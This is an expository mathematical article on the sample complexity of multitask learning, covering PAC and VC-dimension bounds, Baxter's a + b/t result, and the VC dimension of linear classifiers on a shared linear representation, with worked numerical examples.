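# Sample complexity of multitask learning: the fixed cost of a shared representation and the marginal cost per task

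## Tasks, shared representations and the cost of learning one linear classifier

In multitask learning, a system learns several related prediction tasks together, so that data from one task can help with the others. Its sample complexity is the number of labelled examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Recognising faces in personal photo collections is a typical case. Every user has different friends, and most users have labelled too few photographs to train an accurate model from scratch, but faces have the same general structure in everybody's albums. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, describe a common design in which one neural network extracts facial features from any photograph and a final layer, different for each user, maps those features to the names of that user's friends.

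The service builds the feature extractor once and can train it on all the photographs together. The final layer depends on who a user's friends are, so it needs that user's own photographs. Of the labelled photographs the service needs, those used to train the extractor are the fixed cost, and those that each further user needs for a final layer are the marginal cost. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) points out that when there is only one task, it must supply all the examples needed to learn the representation. With t tasks, each supplies about one t-th of them, and this spreading is called amortisation.

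Jonathan Baxter had worked out a general version of the idea by 2000, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (posted online in 2011). His learner faces an environment of related tasks. In handwriting recognition, for example, telling "A" from other characters and telling "B" from other characters are separate tasks, but one preprocessing step can serve all such tasks.

### Tasks, representations and the aim

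A task is a probability distribution P over labelled examples (x, y). The input x is, for most of what follows, a list of d numbers, and the label y is +1 or −1. For one user, x might describe a photograph and y might record whether a particular friend is in it. The distribution covers both the kind of photographs the user takes and how they are labelled, so two users who want to recognise the same friend but take different kinds of photographs have different tasks.

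All tasks share a representation, a map h from inputs to features, which the learner chooses from a class H. In the subject's main example, h maps d numbers to k numbers, with k much smaller than d. Each task j has its own classifier f_j, from a class F, which maps the features to a label. The prediction for task j on input x is f_j(h(x)).

In multitask learning the list of tasks P_1, …, P_t is fixed. The learner receives n independent examples from each, nt in all, and returns one classifier g_j per task. Aliakbarpour and colleagues define success by the average error:

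(1/t) Σ_j err(P_j, g_j) ≤ min over h, f_1, …, f_t of (1/t) Σ_j err(P_j, f_j∘h) + ε

Here err(P, g) is the probability that g mislabels a fresh example from P, and f_j∘h means "apply h, then f_j". The inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. The parameter ε is the excess error tolerated, and δ is the maximum allowed chance that the guarantee fails, for example because the sample was unrepresentative.

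A low average error can hide bad results for individual users. Suppose ε = 0.1 and some representation in H allows a perfect classifier for every user. A system that guesses at random for one user in five and makes no mistakes for the rest still meets the target, because its average error is 0.1. The definition also doesn't cover users who sign up later. Learning for new tasks, or metalearning, has a different target and a different sample complexity.

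### Learning a single task

Before pooling tasks, it helps to know how many examples one task needs alone. The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner has a class of classifiers and a sample of n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), it must return a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class ("approximately correct"). This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it must hold for every distribution of the data.

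In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class makes no errors, so the learner's error must be at most ε. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such classifier, so the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class. The natural method in both settings is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses a classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training sample.

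Why should few mistakes in training mean few mistakes later? For one classifier chosen before anybody looks at the data, the training error is an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, says that it differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). But a learner chooses after looking, and it may pick a classifier that merely had a lucky sample. If the class contains M classifiers, the chance that any one of them is off by more than ε is at most M times as large. It drops below δ once

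n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

From that point on, training error is within ε of true error for every classifier in the class at once. This property, called uniform convergence, makes empirical risk minimisation safe. The chosen classifier's true error is at most ε above its training error, which is no higher than the best classifier's training error, and that is at most ε above the best classifier's true error. The chosen classifier's true error is therefore at most 2ε above the best in the class. The required sample size depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is why large classes can still be learnable.

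Linear classifiers form an infinite class, so ln M is useless for them. We can instead count the labellings they produce on a sample, treating classifiers that agree on every point as the same. The growth function G(n) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on n points. A class shatters a set of n points if it can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of them. The VC dimension v, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Vapnik and Chervonenkis arrived at this notion by generalising the shattering properties of halfspaces, which are the linear classifiers of this section.

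The Sauer–Shelah lemma connects the two quantities. For n > v,

G(n) ≤ (en/v)^v,

where e ≈ 2.718. Up to v points the number of labellings can double with every new point; after that it grows only as a polynomial in n. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. A hundred points in the plane have about 10³⁰ conceivable labellings, and by the lemma straight lines can produce at most about 744,000 of them. The logarithm of the growth function is at most v·ln(en/v), so the VC dimension takes over the role that ln M had for finite classes. One more step makes this rigorous. True error depends on all possible inputs and not only on those in the sample, so the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, and then only 2n points matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, devote chapters to uniform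 convergence and to the VC dimension.

The resulting sample sizes, for a class of VC dimension v, are:

- realizable: of order (v·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε
- agnostic: of order (v + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The agnostic setting needs more data because even the best classifier makes mistakes there. In the realizable setting, a classifier with true error above ε classifies n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn), so a few multiples of 1/ε examples are enough to rule it out. In the agnostic setting, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of, for example, 0.30 from one of 0.30 + ε. Chance fluctuations in the error rate measured on n examples fall below ε only when n reaches about 1/ε².

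Labels without noise do not guarantee the realizable rate, which needs fewer examples. That rate requires a perfect classifier *inside the class*, and the rule for whether a photograph shows the friend may be too complicated for that, even if every photograph has a clear answer. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which every input has a fixed correct label but the class may not contain the true rule. It shows that fewer examples are enough for classes of finite "diameter", in which any two classifiers disagree on a bounded number of inputs. Halfspaces do not have finite diameter, because two of them can disagree on infinitely many inputs. For classes like that, an earlier result of Ben-David and Urner shows that learning requires at least order log(1/δ)/ε² examples, even without label noise.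 A planner who doubts that a linear rule fits perfectly should therefore assume that the number of examples grows as 1/ε².

### The VC dimension of a halfspace

A halfspace labels an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on: f(x) = sign(a·x − w), where a is a vector of d weights and w is a threshold. The class of halfspaces in d dimensions has VC dimension d + 1.

First, a linear classifier can produce any labelling of some set of d + 1 points. One such set is the origin and the d unit vectors, each of which has one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Suppose we want label b_0 at the origin and b_i at the i-th unit vector, each +1 or −1. The classifier with i-th weight b_i and threshold −b_0/2 gives these labels. Its score a·x − w is b_0/2 at the origin, which has the sign of b_0, and b_i + b_0/2 at the i-th unit vector, which has the sign of b_i because b_i is larger in magnitude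 than b_0/2.

Second, any set of d + 2 points in d dimensions has a labelling that no halfspace can produce. By a theorem that Johann Radon published in 1921, the points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect (the convex hull of a group is the smallest convex region that contains it). If a halfspace labelled one group +1 and the other −1, every point in the first group's hull would have a score of at least zero and every point in the second group's hull would have a score below zero. This is impossible because the hulls share a point. In the plane, for example, no straight line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

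The number d + 1 is also the number of parameters, d weights and a threshold. Halfspaces whose boundary must pass through the origin have no threshold, and their VC dimension is d.

### The baseline in numbers

Take a single user, photographs described by d = 1000 numbers, a permitted error of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05. Assume that some halfspace labels this user's photographs perfectly. A textbook condition, which Aliakbarpour and colleagues restate, says that with

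n ≥ (8/ε)·(v·ln(16/ε) + ln(2/δ))

examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class with true error above ε makes at least one mistake on the sample. Any halfspace that fits the whole sample then has error at most ε.

With v = 1001, the first term in the bracket is 1001 × ln 160 ≈ 5,080 and the second is ln 40 ≈ 3.7. Multiplying their sum by 80 gives about 407,000 examples. Nearly all of these come from the dimension term. The confidence term adds about 300, and tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would add only about 300 more.

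No user has 407,000 labelled photographs or would need that many. The condition is so demanding partly because it covers every halfspace that fits the data, including the worst one. The logarithmic factor arises for the same reason. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) cites a construction in which empirical risk minimisation requires the factor log(1/ε), while Steve Hanneke showed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) that a better-designed learner avoids it for any class of finite VC dimension.

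For halfspaces, the familiar support vector machine is enough. Among all halfspaces that fit the sample, it picks the one with the widest gap between the two classes. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that this method needs only order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting, which settled a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974. Their explicit bound gives about 29,800 examples in the case above, one fourteenth of the textbook figure.

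The reason is easiest to see for the average error over repeated samples. At most d + 1 of the training points determine the machine's final halfspace, and deleting any other point leaves it unchanged. Suppose we have n + 1 examples and leave out each in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. The machine can make a mistake only when the missing point is one of those d + 1. The average error after n examples is therefore at most (d + 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 0.1 at about 10,000 examples. According to a note by Chervonenkis that Bousquet and colleagues cite, this bound on the average error dates from 1966. It was harder to prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and has no extra logarithmic factor.

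Even the figure of 10,000 examples is for the least favourable data. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) studied an easier case, where inputs have independent Gaussian coordinates and a randomly drawn halfspace labels them without noise. When n is large compared with d, the widest-gap halfspace has an error of about 0.500·d/n. This implies that about 5,000 examples are needed, although the formula is only approximate at five examples per dimension. The best possible method in this setting has an error of about 0.4417·d/n, so a better method would gain little. The formulas describe the limit of very large d, but simulations of standard training methods at d = 1000 agreed with them very closely.

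The table sets the four estimates side by side and then changes one quantity at a time, with δ = 0.05 wherever it applies.

| Basis of the estimate | d = 1000, ε = 0.1 | d = 2000, ε = 0.1 | d = 1000, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook condition, any halfspace that fits the sample | 407,000 | 813,000 | 924,000 |
| Support vector machine, with probability 1 − δ (Bousquet and colleagues) | 29,800 | 59,500 | 57,600 |
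| Support vector machine, average error | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels (Aubin and colleagues) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The rows differ by a factor of about eighty from top to bottom, so none of them reliably predicts how many examples a particular data set will need. But the requirement scales in nearly the same way along each row. Doubling the dimension doubles it, and halving the error roughly doubles it too. No learner can avoid this scaling in the worst case, because in general any method needs at least order (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples, as Ben-David and colleagues note in their survey of the classical results. The scaling is more useful than the absolute numbers for deciding whether to share a representation, since that decision depends on the ratio of two requirements, and most of the uncertain constant cancels when both come from the same bound.

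Suppose the service already had a perfect representation with k = 10 features. Each user would then need only a halfspace in ten dimensions, which has VC dimension 11, and the textbook condition would fall from 407,000 examples to about 4,800. A thousand users would need about 4.8 million examples in total, compared with about 407 million if they learned separately in the original 1000 dimensions. But the service has to learn the representation from the same photographs. To work out how many examples that takes, one has to treat the representation and all the task-specific classifiers as a single composite class with its own VC dimension.

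## Bounding the total: treating all tasks as one learning problem

A multitask learner returns one representation and t task-specific classifiers. We can write all of them as a single function g of two arguments, the number j of a task and an input x:

g(j, x) = f_j(h(x)).

In the photo service, j is a user's account number and x is a photograph. The composite class contains one function of this form for each choice of a representation h from H and classifiers f_1, …, f_t from F. Each function uses a single h for all accounts, and nothing else links the tasks.

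A training example is now an account number, a photograph and a label, and the learner has nt of them. The average error over tasks is the probability that g mislabels an example drawn from a randomly chosen task. Multitask learning therefore has the form of ordinary learning with one large class. Let V be the VC dimension of that class, where each point is a pair of a task and an input.

Pooling the tasks saves no samples if V grows in proportion to t from the first task on. If V instead starts high and then rises slowly, each further task requires few additional samples.

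### Counting when the classes are finite

Suppose first that H and F are finite. To pick a composite function, we choose one of |H| representations and then, for each of the t tasks, one of |F| classifiers. The composite class thus has at most |H|·|F|^t members. A class needs at least 2^v members to produce all labellings of v points, so, as Aliakbarpour and colleagues note,

V ≤ log₂|H| + t·log₂|F|.

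The base-2 logarithm of a class's size is the number of bits needed to single out one member. In their simplest form, the fixed cost is the number of bits for the representation, which enters the bound once, and the marginal cost is the number of bits for a classifier, which enters t times, once per task.

If log₂|H| = 10,000 and log₂|F| = 10, a representation takes 10,000 bits to specify, about as many as 312 parameters stored at 32 bits each, and each task has 1,024 possible classifiers. Learning one task alone means determining both the representation and the classifier, which takes 10,010 bits. A thousand tasks learned separately therefore need about 10 million bits. If they share a representation, they need 20,000 bits, half for the representation and half for the classifiers.

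For finite classes it takes only a few lines to turn bits into examples. Consider the realizable setting and a composite function whose error on task j is ε_j, with an average above ε. It fits all n examples of task j with probability (1 − ε_j)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−ε_j·n). Multiplying over the tasks gives at most exp(−εnt), however unevenly the errors fall on the tasks. There are at most |H|·|F|^t such functions, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below δ once

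nt ≥ (ln|H| + t·ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a thousand tasks, this comes to about 139,000 examples, or 139 per task. A task learned alone needs about 69,400.

The fixed cost can also be small. Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Learning via Shared Features*, studied inputs made of d yes-or-no attributes, of which only k matter to any of the tasks. A representation is then a choice of k attributes. For d = 1000 and k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ choices, so log₂|H| is about 78. Suppose each task's label is a parity, which depends on whether the number of attributes present from some subset of the ten is even or odd. There are 1,024 subsets, so log₂|F| is 10, as before, and t tasks together need at most 78 + 10t bits.

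| Tasks | Bits per task, 10,000-bit representation | Saving over learning alone | Bits per task, 78-bit representation | Saving over learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 9.9 times | 17.8 | 4.4 times |
| 100 | 110 | 91 times | 10.8 | 7.2 times |
| 1,000 | 20 | 500 times | 10.1 | 7.7 times |
| 10,000 | 11 | 910 times | 10.0 | 7.8 times |

With the large representation, the saving is almost equal to the number of tasks until the representation's share per task falls to about the size of a classifier, at a thousand tasks. With the small representation, a hundred tasks already give nearly all the possible saving.

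In the parity case, a task on its own needs about 78 bits, not the 88 given by adding the two logarithms. The sum counts every pair of a ten-attribute set and a subset of it separately, though many pairs give the same parity. Counting gives only an upper bound on V, which can be much smaller for particular classes.

### The theorem for general classes

Linear representations form an infinite class, so we can't bound the sample complexity by counting them and must use the VC dimension instead. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved the following for any H and F.

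- In the realizable setting, a total nt of order (V·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε is enough.
- In the agnostic setting, a total of order V·log(1/δ) / ε² is enough.
- If nt is below a constant fraction of V, no learner can guarantee an average error of at most 1/8 with probability 7/8, even in the realizable setting.

The sufficient totals look like the single-task bounds with V in place of v and nt in place of n, but they do not follow directly from those bounds. A multitask sample has exactly n examples from each task. User 1's examples come from P_1 and user 2's from P_2, so the examples are independent but not identically distributed. The textbook theorem would apply as it stands if the service picked a user at random for every photograph it collected, because all the examples would then come from one distribution.

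The general bound is also cruder than the count for finite classes. At ε = 0.1, the textbook condition for a single task requires about 400 examples per unit of VC dimension, while the finite-class count requires about 7 per bit. The factor cancels when we compare sharing a representation with learning each task alone.

### Why fitting the pooled sample is enough

In the realizable setting, the learner picks any composite function that fits all nt examples. It fails only if the class contains a misleading function, one that fits all the examples but has an average error above ε. The proof bounds the probability that the class contains such a function.

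Like the single-task proof, the multitask proof begins with an imaginary second sample, called a ghost sample, with n fresh examples from each task. A function with average error above ε is expected to make more than εnt mistakes on the ghost sample. Its mistakes on different examples are independent, so once nt is a few multiples of 1/ε, it makes at least half the expected number with probability at least one half. The probability that a misleading function exists is therefore at most twice the probability that some function fits the whole real sample and gets more than a fraction ε/2 of the ghost sample wrong. This second event depends only on the 2nt examples in the two samples.

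We pair the i-th real example of each task with the i-th ghost example of the same task, toss a fair coin for each pair, and swap the two examples if it lands heads. Both examples come from the same P_j, so the swaps do not change the joint distribution of the examples. Swapping photographs between two users' albums would change it, because each user's photographs come from a different distribution. The proof in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* also swaps examples only within a task, for the same reason.

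With the 2nt examples fixed, only the coins are random. For any one composite function, the event happens only if the function makes more than εnt/2 mistakes and they all land on the ghost side. Each mistake lands there with probability one half, independently of the others, so the event has probability at most 2^(−εnt/2).

It remains to cover all the functions at once. As with a single task, one function per labelling of the 2nt examples is enough. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the composite class produces at most (2e·nt/V)^V labellings. The probability that a misleading function exists is then at most

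2 · (2e·nt/V)^V · 2^(−εnt/2).

The number of labellings grows only polynomially with nt, while the last factor shrinks exponentially. The product falls below δ when nt reaches order (V·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Aliakbarpour and colleagues omit the agnostic proof, which they treat as a standard extension. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* uses the same swaps but compares the error rates on the two halves, because even the best function may now make mistakes on both. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference and gives the same 1/ε² dependence as for a single task.

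The proof controls the average error over tasks. A guarantee for every task is impossible in general, as Bairaktari and colleagues show. Suppose all tasks but the last depend on a single attribute, and the last depends on the other k − 1. Examples from the single-attribute tasks carry no information about those k − 1 attributes, so the last task needs as many examples of its own as if it were learned alone. Requiring an average error of ε/t would keep every task's error below ε, but in the realizable setting it would raise the sufficient total by a factor of at least t, eliminating the saving from learning the tasks together.

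### Why fewer examples fail

The lower bound uses tasks built to be as uninformative as possible. Suppose V is several times larger than nt. The composite class shatters some set of V task-input pairs. Most of these pairs may belong to one task, but we can spread them more evenly. If task 1 has extra points and task 2 has none, we reassign some of task 1's inputs to task 2. The class still shatters the new set, because task 2 can use the same classifier as task 1. After we discard some leftovers, every task has at least 2n points.

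Let each task's inputs be uniformly distributed over its own points, and fix the label of every point by a fair coin toss. For any outcome of the tosses, some composite function fits all the labels, so the problem is realizable. The learner's n examples per task cover at most half of that task's points. Any prediction on an unseen point is wrong with probability 1/2, so the expected average error is at least 1/4. Since the average error cannot exceed 1, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/8, and this also holds for at least one fixed labelling.

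This argument fixes the error at 1/8, so the formal lower bound contains no ε. Under the stronger, informal version of the theorem in the paper's introduction, learning is possible "if and only if" nt reaches V/ε², or V·log(1/ε)/ε in the realizable setting. For a single task, the usual way to bring ε into the lower bound is to put most of the probability on one easy input and a share of order ε on the hard ones, so that only about εn of the n examples are informative. The same change should work for many tasks, but the published proof does not include it.

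Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* had already proved a lower bound with the full 1/ε² for the agnostic setting. It measures complexity by D, the largest n for which the class shatters some set with exactly n points in each task. When ε and δ are below 1/64, any learner given fewer than order (D + log(1/δ)/t)/ε² examples per task fails on some set of tasks. The reassignment of points described above shows that D is V/t up to a constant factor, provided V is at least a few times t. So the two papers together show that the agnostic total is of order V/ε², apart from the dependence on δ and logarithmic factors.

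### How large the total can be

To use the theorem, one needs V. Without knowing anything specific about H and F, we can place it between two limits. Write F∘H for the class of all classifiers f∘h that a single task could use. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that

max{ t·VC(F), VC(F∘H) } ≤ V ≤ t·VC(F∘H).

If the learner is given the correct representation, only the term t·VC(F) remains. The learner still has to find a separate classifier for each task, so the number of examples per task cannot fall below the order of VC(F), however many tasks there are. This part of the bound assumes that some h in H reaches every point of the feature space, and it can fail otherwise. For example, if every h mapped all inputs to the same feature vector, each task's classifier would have to give all inputs the same label, and V would be at most t even for a very rich F.

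The term VC(F∘H) covers the case where all tasks are secretly the same task. The nt examples then form one large sample for one problem, and there must be enough of them to solve it. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so dividing by t gives

V/t ≥ ½ · ( VC(F) + VC(F∘H)/t ).

Every pair of classes thus has a floor of the familiar shape, with one part that stays and one part that shrinks as 1/t.

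At the upper limit, each task needs as many examples as it would if learned alone. V cannot exceed this limit because, whenever the composite class shatters a set, F∘H must shatter the points belonging to each task, so each task contributes at most VC(F∘H) points. By this bound, pooling never increases the number of examples needed. It can still make the result worse, because the learner is compared only with classifiers that share a representation, and if no h suits all the tasks, even the best of these may be poor.

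Some problems reach the upper limit. Suppose a representation consists of k features, each a yes-or-no classifier from a class of VC dimension v, and each task uses one of these features as its prediction. If the number of tasks t is at most k, each task can use a different feature, and these features can be unrelated. V then equals tv, so sharing the representation gives no savings.

With more tasks than features, some tasks have to use the same one. Koby Crammer and Yishay Mansour analysed this case in 2012. *ManiBox* (2024), a robotics paper that treats each position at which a robot must grasp an object as a task, restates their bound: V is at most of order

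t·log k + k·v·log(tkv).

The marginal cost is only log k, because a new task only has to pick one of k existing classifiers. The fixed cost is the cost of learning k classifiers, times a factor that grows logarithmically with t. For k = 8, v = 1000 and t = 1000, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant, the total is about 186,000, compared with 1,000,000 for separate learning. The individual tasks account for only about 3,000 of the 186,000. In the robotics application, v is roughly the number of parameters of a neural network and far exceeds the number of tasks, so the paper drops the marginal term.

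### Baxter's a + b/t

The division into a shared part and a part per task is much older than the VC theorem for composite classes. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, proved that for a fixed set of t tasks with a common representation, it is enough to have

n = O(a + b/t)

examples per task, where a depends on the class of task-specific predictors and b on the class of representations. Tasks that learn independently need O(a + b) each.

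His theorem applies to predictions on a continuous scale and any bounded loss, such as squared error. Classes of such predictors are usually infinite and have no labellings to count, so Baxter counted approximations instead. The covering number of a class F at scale r is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F lies within distance r of one of them. For predictors, the distance is the average difference in loss over the data, and the covering number, written C(r, F), is the largest value over all data distributions.

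Two representations h and h′ need a different distance, because they do not make predictions themselves. Baxter measured how much replacing one with the other could change the loss. For each example, he took the largest difference between the losses of f∘h and f∘h′ over all predictors f, and then averaged it over the data. Let C(r, H) be the covering number of H under this distance.

Any composite function now has a close approximation. Replace h by the nearest representation in the cover of H, at scale r₂. This changes the average loss by at most r₂, whatever the predictors are. With that representation in place, replace each f_j by the nearest predictor in a cover of F, at scale r₁. The total change is at most r₁ + r₂, and the number of possible results is at most

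C(r₁, F)^t · C(r₂, H).

This is the product |F|^t·|H| from the finite case, with covering numbers in place of class sizes. Its logarithm, divided by t, is ln C(r₁, F) + (1/t)·ln C(r₂, H). So a is ln C(r₁, F) and b is ln(4·C(r₂, H)/δ), both up to the same factor, which depends on the accuracy.

The accuracy target fixes only the sum r₁ + r₂, and the best way to divide it changes with the number of tasks, as Baxter points out in a footnote, so a and b are not quite constants. Any fixed division still gives a valid bound, which means a + b/t remains an upper bound for all t, though choosing the division separately for each t could lower it somewhat.

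In a short companion paper from the same year, *Learning Model Bias* (1995), Baxter looked at the ratio between the examples one task needs alone and the examples each of t tasks needs when they learn together. On these bounds it is about

(a + b) / (a + b/t),

which lies between 1 and t. It is close to t when b is so large that even b/t exceeds a. Then there is little to learn for a single task once the representation is known, and nearly all the information in every example goes into the representation. It is close to 1 when a is much larger than b, since the task-specific predictors do most of the work and each task has to learn its own. The savings in the table above follow the same formula almost exactly for the large representation.

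### What changed with the VC dimension

Baxter's covering numbers are finite only under extra conditions. For neural networks, he assumed bounded weights and units whose output changes gradually with their input. A halfspace violates the second condition because its output jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary. If two representations h and h′ map an input x to different points, however close, some halfspace separates those points and gives them opposite labels. The largest difference in loss is therefore 1 on every input where the representations disagree. Two linear maps with slightly different coefficients disagree on almost every input when the inputs have a continuous distribution, so the distance between them is 1. The linear maps therefore have no finite cover, b is infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee.

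One solution is to assume a margin, meaning that inputs stay away from the boundary, so that small changes in the features don't change the labels. Counting labellings makes this assumption unnecessary, because a composite class of finite VC dimension produces finitely many labellings on 2nt given examples, however abruptly its classifiers jump. Aliakbarpour and colleagues name the absence of margin assumptions as one of their main advances over Baxter. For a fixed set of tasks, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because a later part of Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* already replaces covering numbers with a growth function for yes-or-no labels. It uses that function to derive upper and lower bounds for networks of hard-threshold units with unrestricted weights. For multitask learning, the newer paper adds a statement in terms of the ordinary VC dimension of one class.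 It also determines V for linear classes up to a constant factor, showing that it is of order dk + kt when there are more than k tasks.

The VC bounds on sample complexity still have two parts and are still worst-case. Because they hold for every distribution of the data, they have to grow with the input dimension, even for data with wide margins, where far fewer examples would be enough. They also cover only the amount of data, and searching the whole composite class for a function that fits may take an impractical amount of computing time.

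A later paper, *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, studies learning tasks one after another. For linear regression with noise, it obtains a total sample size of order (kt + dk³)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Again, only the first term grows with the number of tasks, t. To extend the analysis to classification with randomly flipped labels, the paper uses a multitask guarantee of the kind discussed above, based on the VC dimension.

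## Calculating the two costs for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers on a shared linear representation, we can calculate the VC dimension V of the composite class to within a constant factor, and exactly when there are few tasks. The representation multiplies the input by a matrix B with k rows and d columns, so h(x) = Bx. Each row holds d weights and produces one feature. Task j then applies its own halfspace to the k features:

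g(j, x) = sign(a_j·Bx − w_j).

Here a_j is a vector of k weights and w_j is a threshold. Suppose the photo service describes each photograph by d = 1000 numbers and uses k = 10 features. Then B contains 10,000 numbers shared by all users, and each user adds 11 more.

The product a_j·Bx equals c_j·x, where c_j is the sum of the rows of B, each multiplied by the matching entry of a_j. Every task therefore still uses a halfspace in the original d dimensions. Sharing adds one restriction, which is that the weight vectors c_1, …, c_t must all be combinations of the same k rows. Aliakbarpour and colleagues worked out what this restriction does to the VC dimension:

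- if t ≤ k, then V = t(d + 1)
- if t > k, then V is of order dk + kt.

The second formula requires k ≤ d. The published theorem is stated for all t, d and k, but the proof of its lower bound uses a matrix B whose outputs fill the whole k-dimensional feature space, and no such matrix exists when k > d. For example, if each input is a single number and k = 10, all ten features are multiples of that number. Each task's classifier is then a threshold on a line, with VC dimension 2, so V is 2t, not of order 10t. When k > d, one can replace k by d because the extra features add nothing.

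### Up to k tasks

With at most k tasks, each task can have its own row of B. We set row j to any weight vector we choose for task j, and let a_j have a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Then c_j is row j, so the shared representation doesn't restrict the tasks, and they can use any t halfspaces in d dimensions.

The composite class has VC dimension t(d + 1). Halfspaces can shatter some set of d + 1 inputs, and pairing each of these inputs with each of the t tasks gives t(d + 1) positions, where a position is a pair of a task and an input. Each task can label its d + 1 inputs in any way, whatever the other tasks do, so the composite class shatters all the positions. It cannot shatter a larger set, because no task can contribute more than d + 1 positions.

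A small case has d = 3 and k = t = 2. The inputs are the origin and the three unit vectors, and with two tasks they make eight positions. Suppose we want these labels:

| | (0,0,0) | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, label | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Task 1, score | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Task 2, label | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Task 2, score | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

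For each task we use the earlier recipe for a single halfspace, where the weights are the labels at the unit vectors and the threshold is minus half the label at the origin. This gives B the rows (1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −1), with thresholds −0.5 and 0.5. The scores in the table have the right signs, and the same recipe works for all 2⁸ = 256 labellings of the eight positions.

Both rows of B are now taken, so a third task would have to use a combination of them. In any such combination the third weight is minus the first, so the score at the origin is the average of the scores at (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). The third task therefore cannot label both of those points +1 and the origin −1. A different B might suit all three tasks, but finding a B that suits every task becomes harder as the number of tasks grows.

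### More than k tasks: the upper bound

To bound V from above, we fix the inputs and treat the parameters of the classifiers as the unknowns. Written out, the score at the position (j, x) is

Σ_r Σ_s a_jr·B_rs·x_s − w_j,

where r runs over the k features and s over the d coordinates of the input. The numbers x_s are known. Each term of the double sum multiplies one unknown entry of a_j by one unknown entry of B, so the score is a polynomial of degree 2 in the unknowns. There are dk of them in B, kt in the weight vectors a_1, …, a_t and t in the thresholds. Write q = dk + kt + t for their total.

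A set of N positions gives N such polynomials, and the labels are their signs. The class shatters the set only if the polynomials can take all 2^N combinations of signs as the unknowns vary.

Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, proved a limit on the number of combinations. If N polynomials in q unknowns have degree at most ℓ, and N is at least q, they produce at most

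(4eℓN/q)^q

different patterns of signs. The case of one unknown shows why there should be such a limit. A polynomial of degree ℓ that is not always zero has at most ℓ zeros, so the zeros of N polynomials cut the line into at most ℓN + 1 intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval. With more unknowns, the places where the polynomials are zero are curved surfaces, and they cut the space of parameters into regions. Warren's theorem bounds the number of regions. For fixed q, it grows only as a power of N, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with every new position.

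Regions and labellings do not match exactly, because a region contains no points where a polynomial is exactly zero, but a classifier has to label such an input too. *Generalization Error Bounds for Collaborative Prediction with Low-Rank Matrices* (Srebro, Alon and Jaakkola, 2004) handles this by shifting every polynomial by a constant too small to change any nonzero sign. Here, lowering each threshold very slightly is enough. A score of zero, which already counts as +1, becomes positive, and no label changes.

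Now set ℓ = 2 and N = 8q. Warren's limit is (64e)^q, or about 174^q. Shattering 8q positions would take 2^(8q) = 256^q patterns, which is more. So the class cannot shatter 8q positions, and

V ≤ 8(dk + kt + t).

Srebro and colleagues used the same argument for recommendations. Suppose a site wants to predict which of 1,000 items each of 1,000 users will like. It assumes that every item has ten unknown features, that every user has ten unknown weights, and that a user likes an item when the weighted sum of its features is positive. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill in the table of likes and dislikes. The model has 20,000 unknowns, and by Warren's theorem it can produce at most about 2^202,000 of these tables. Because most possible tables don't fit the model, the site can infer something about the rest of the table from a sample of its entries.

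### The lower bounds

Two lower bounds show that V cannot be much smaller than this.

The general bound V ≥ t·VC(F) gives the part that grows with t. It requires a representation that reaches every point of the feature space. Because k ≤ d, we can use a matrix B that keeps only the first k coordinates of the input. Halfspaces in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1, so V ≥ kt + t.

For the part that depends on d, we can ignore all but k of the tasks. As before, each of those k tasks can have its own row of B, so V ≥ k(d + 1) = dk + k.

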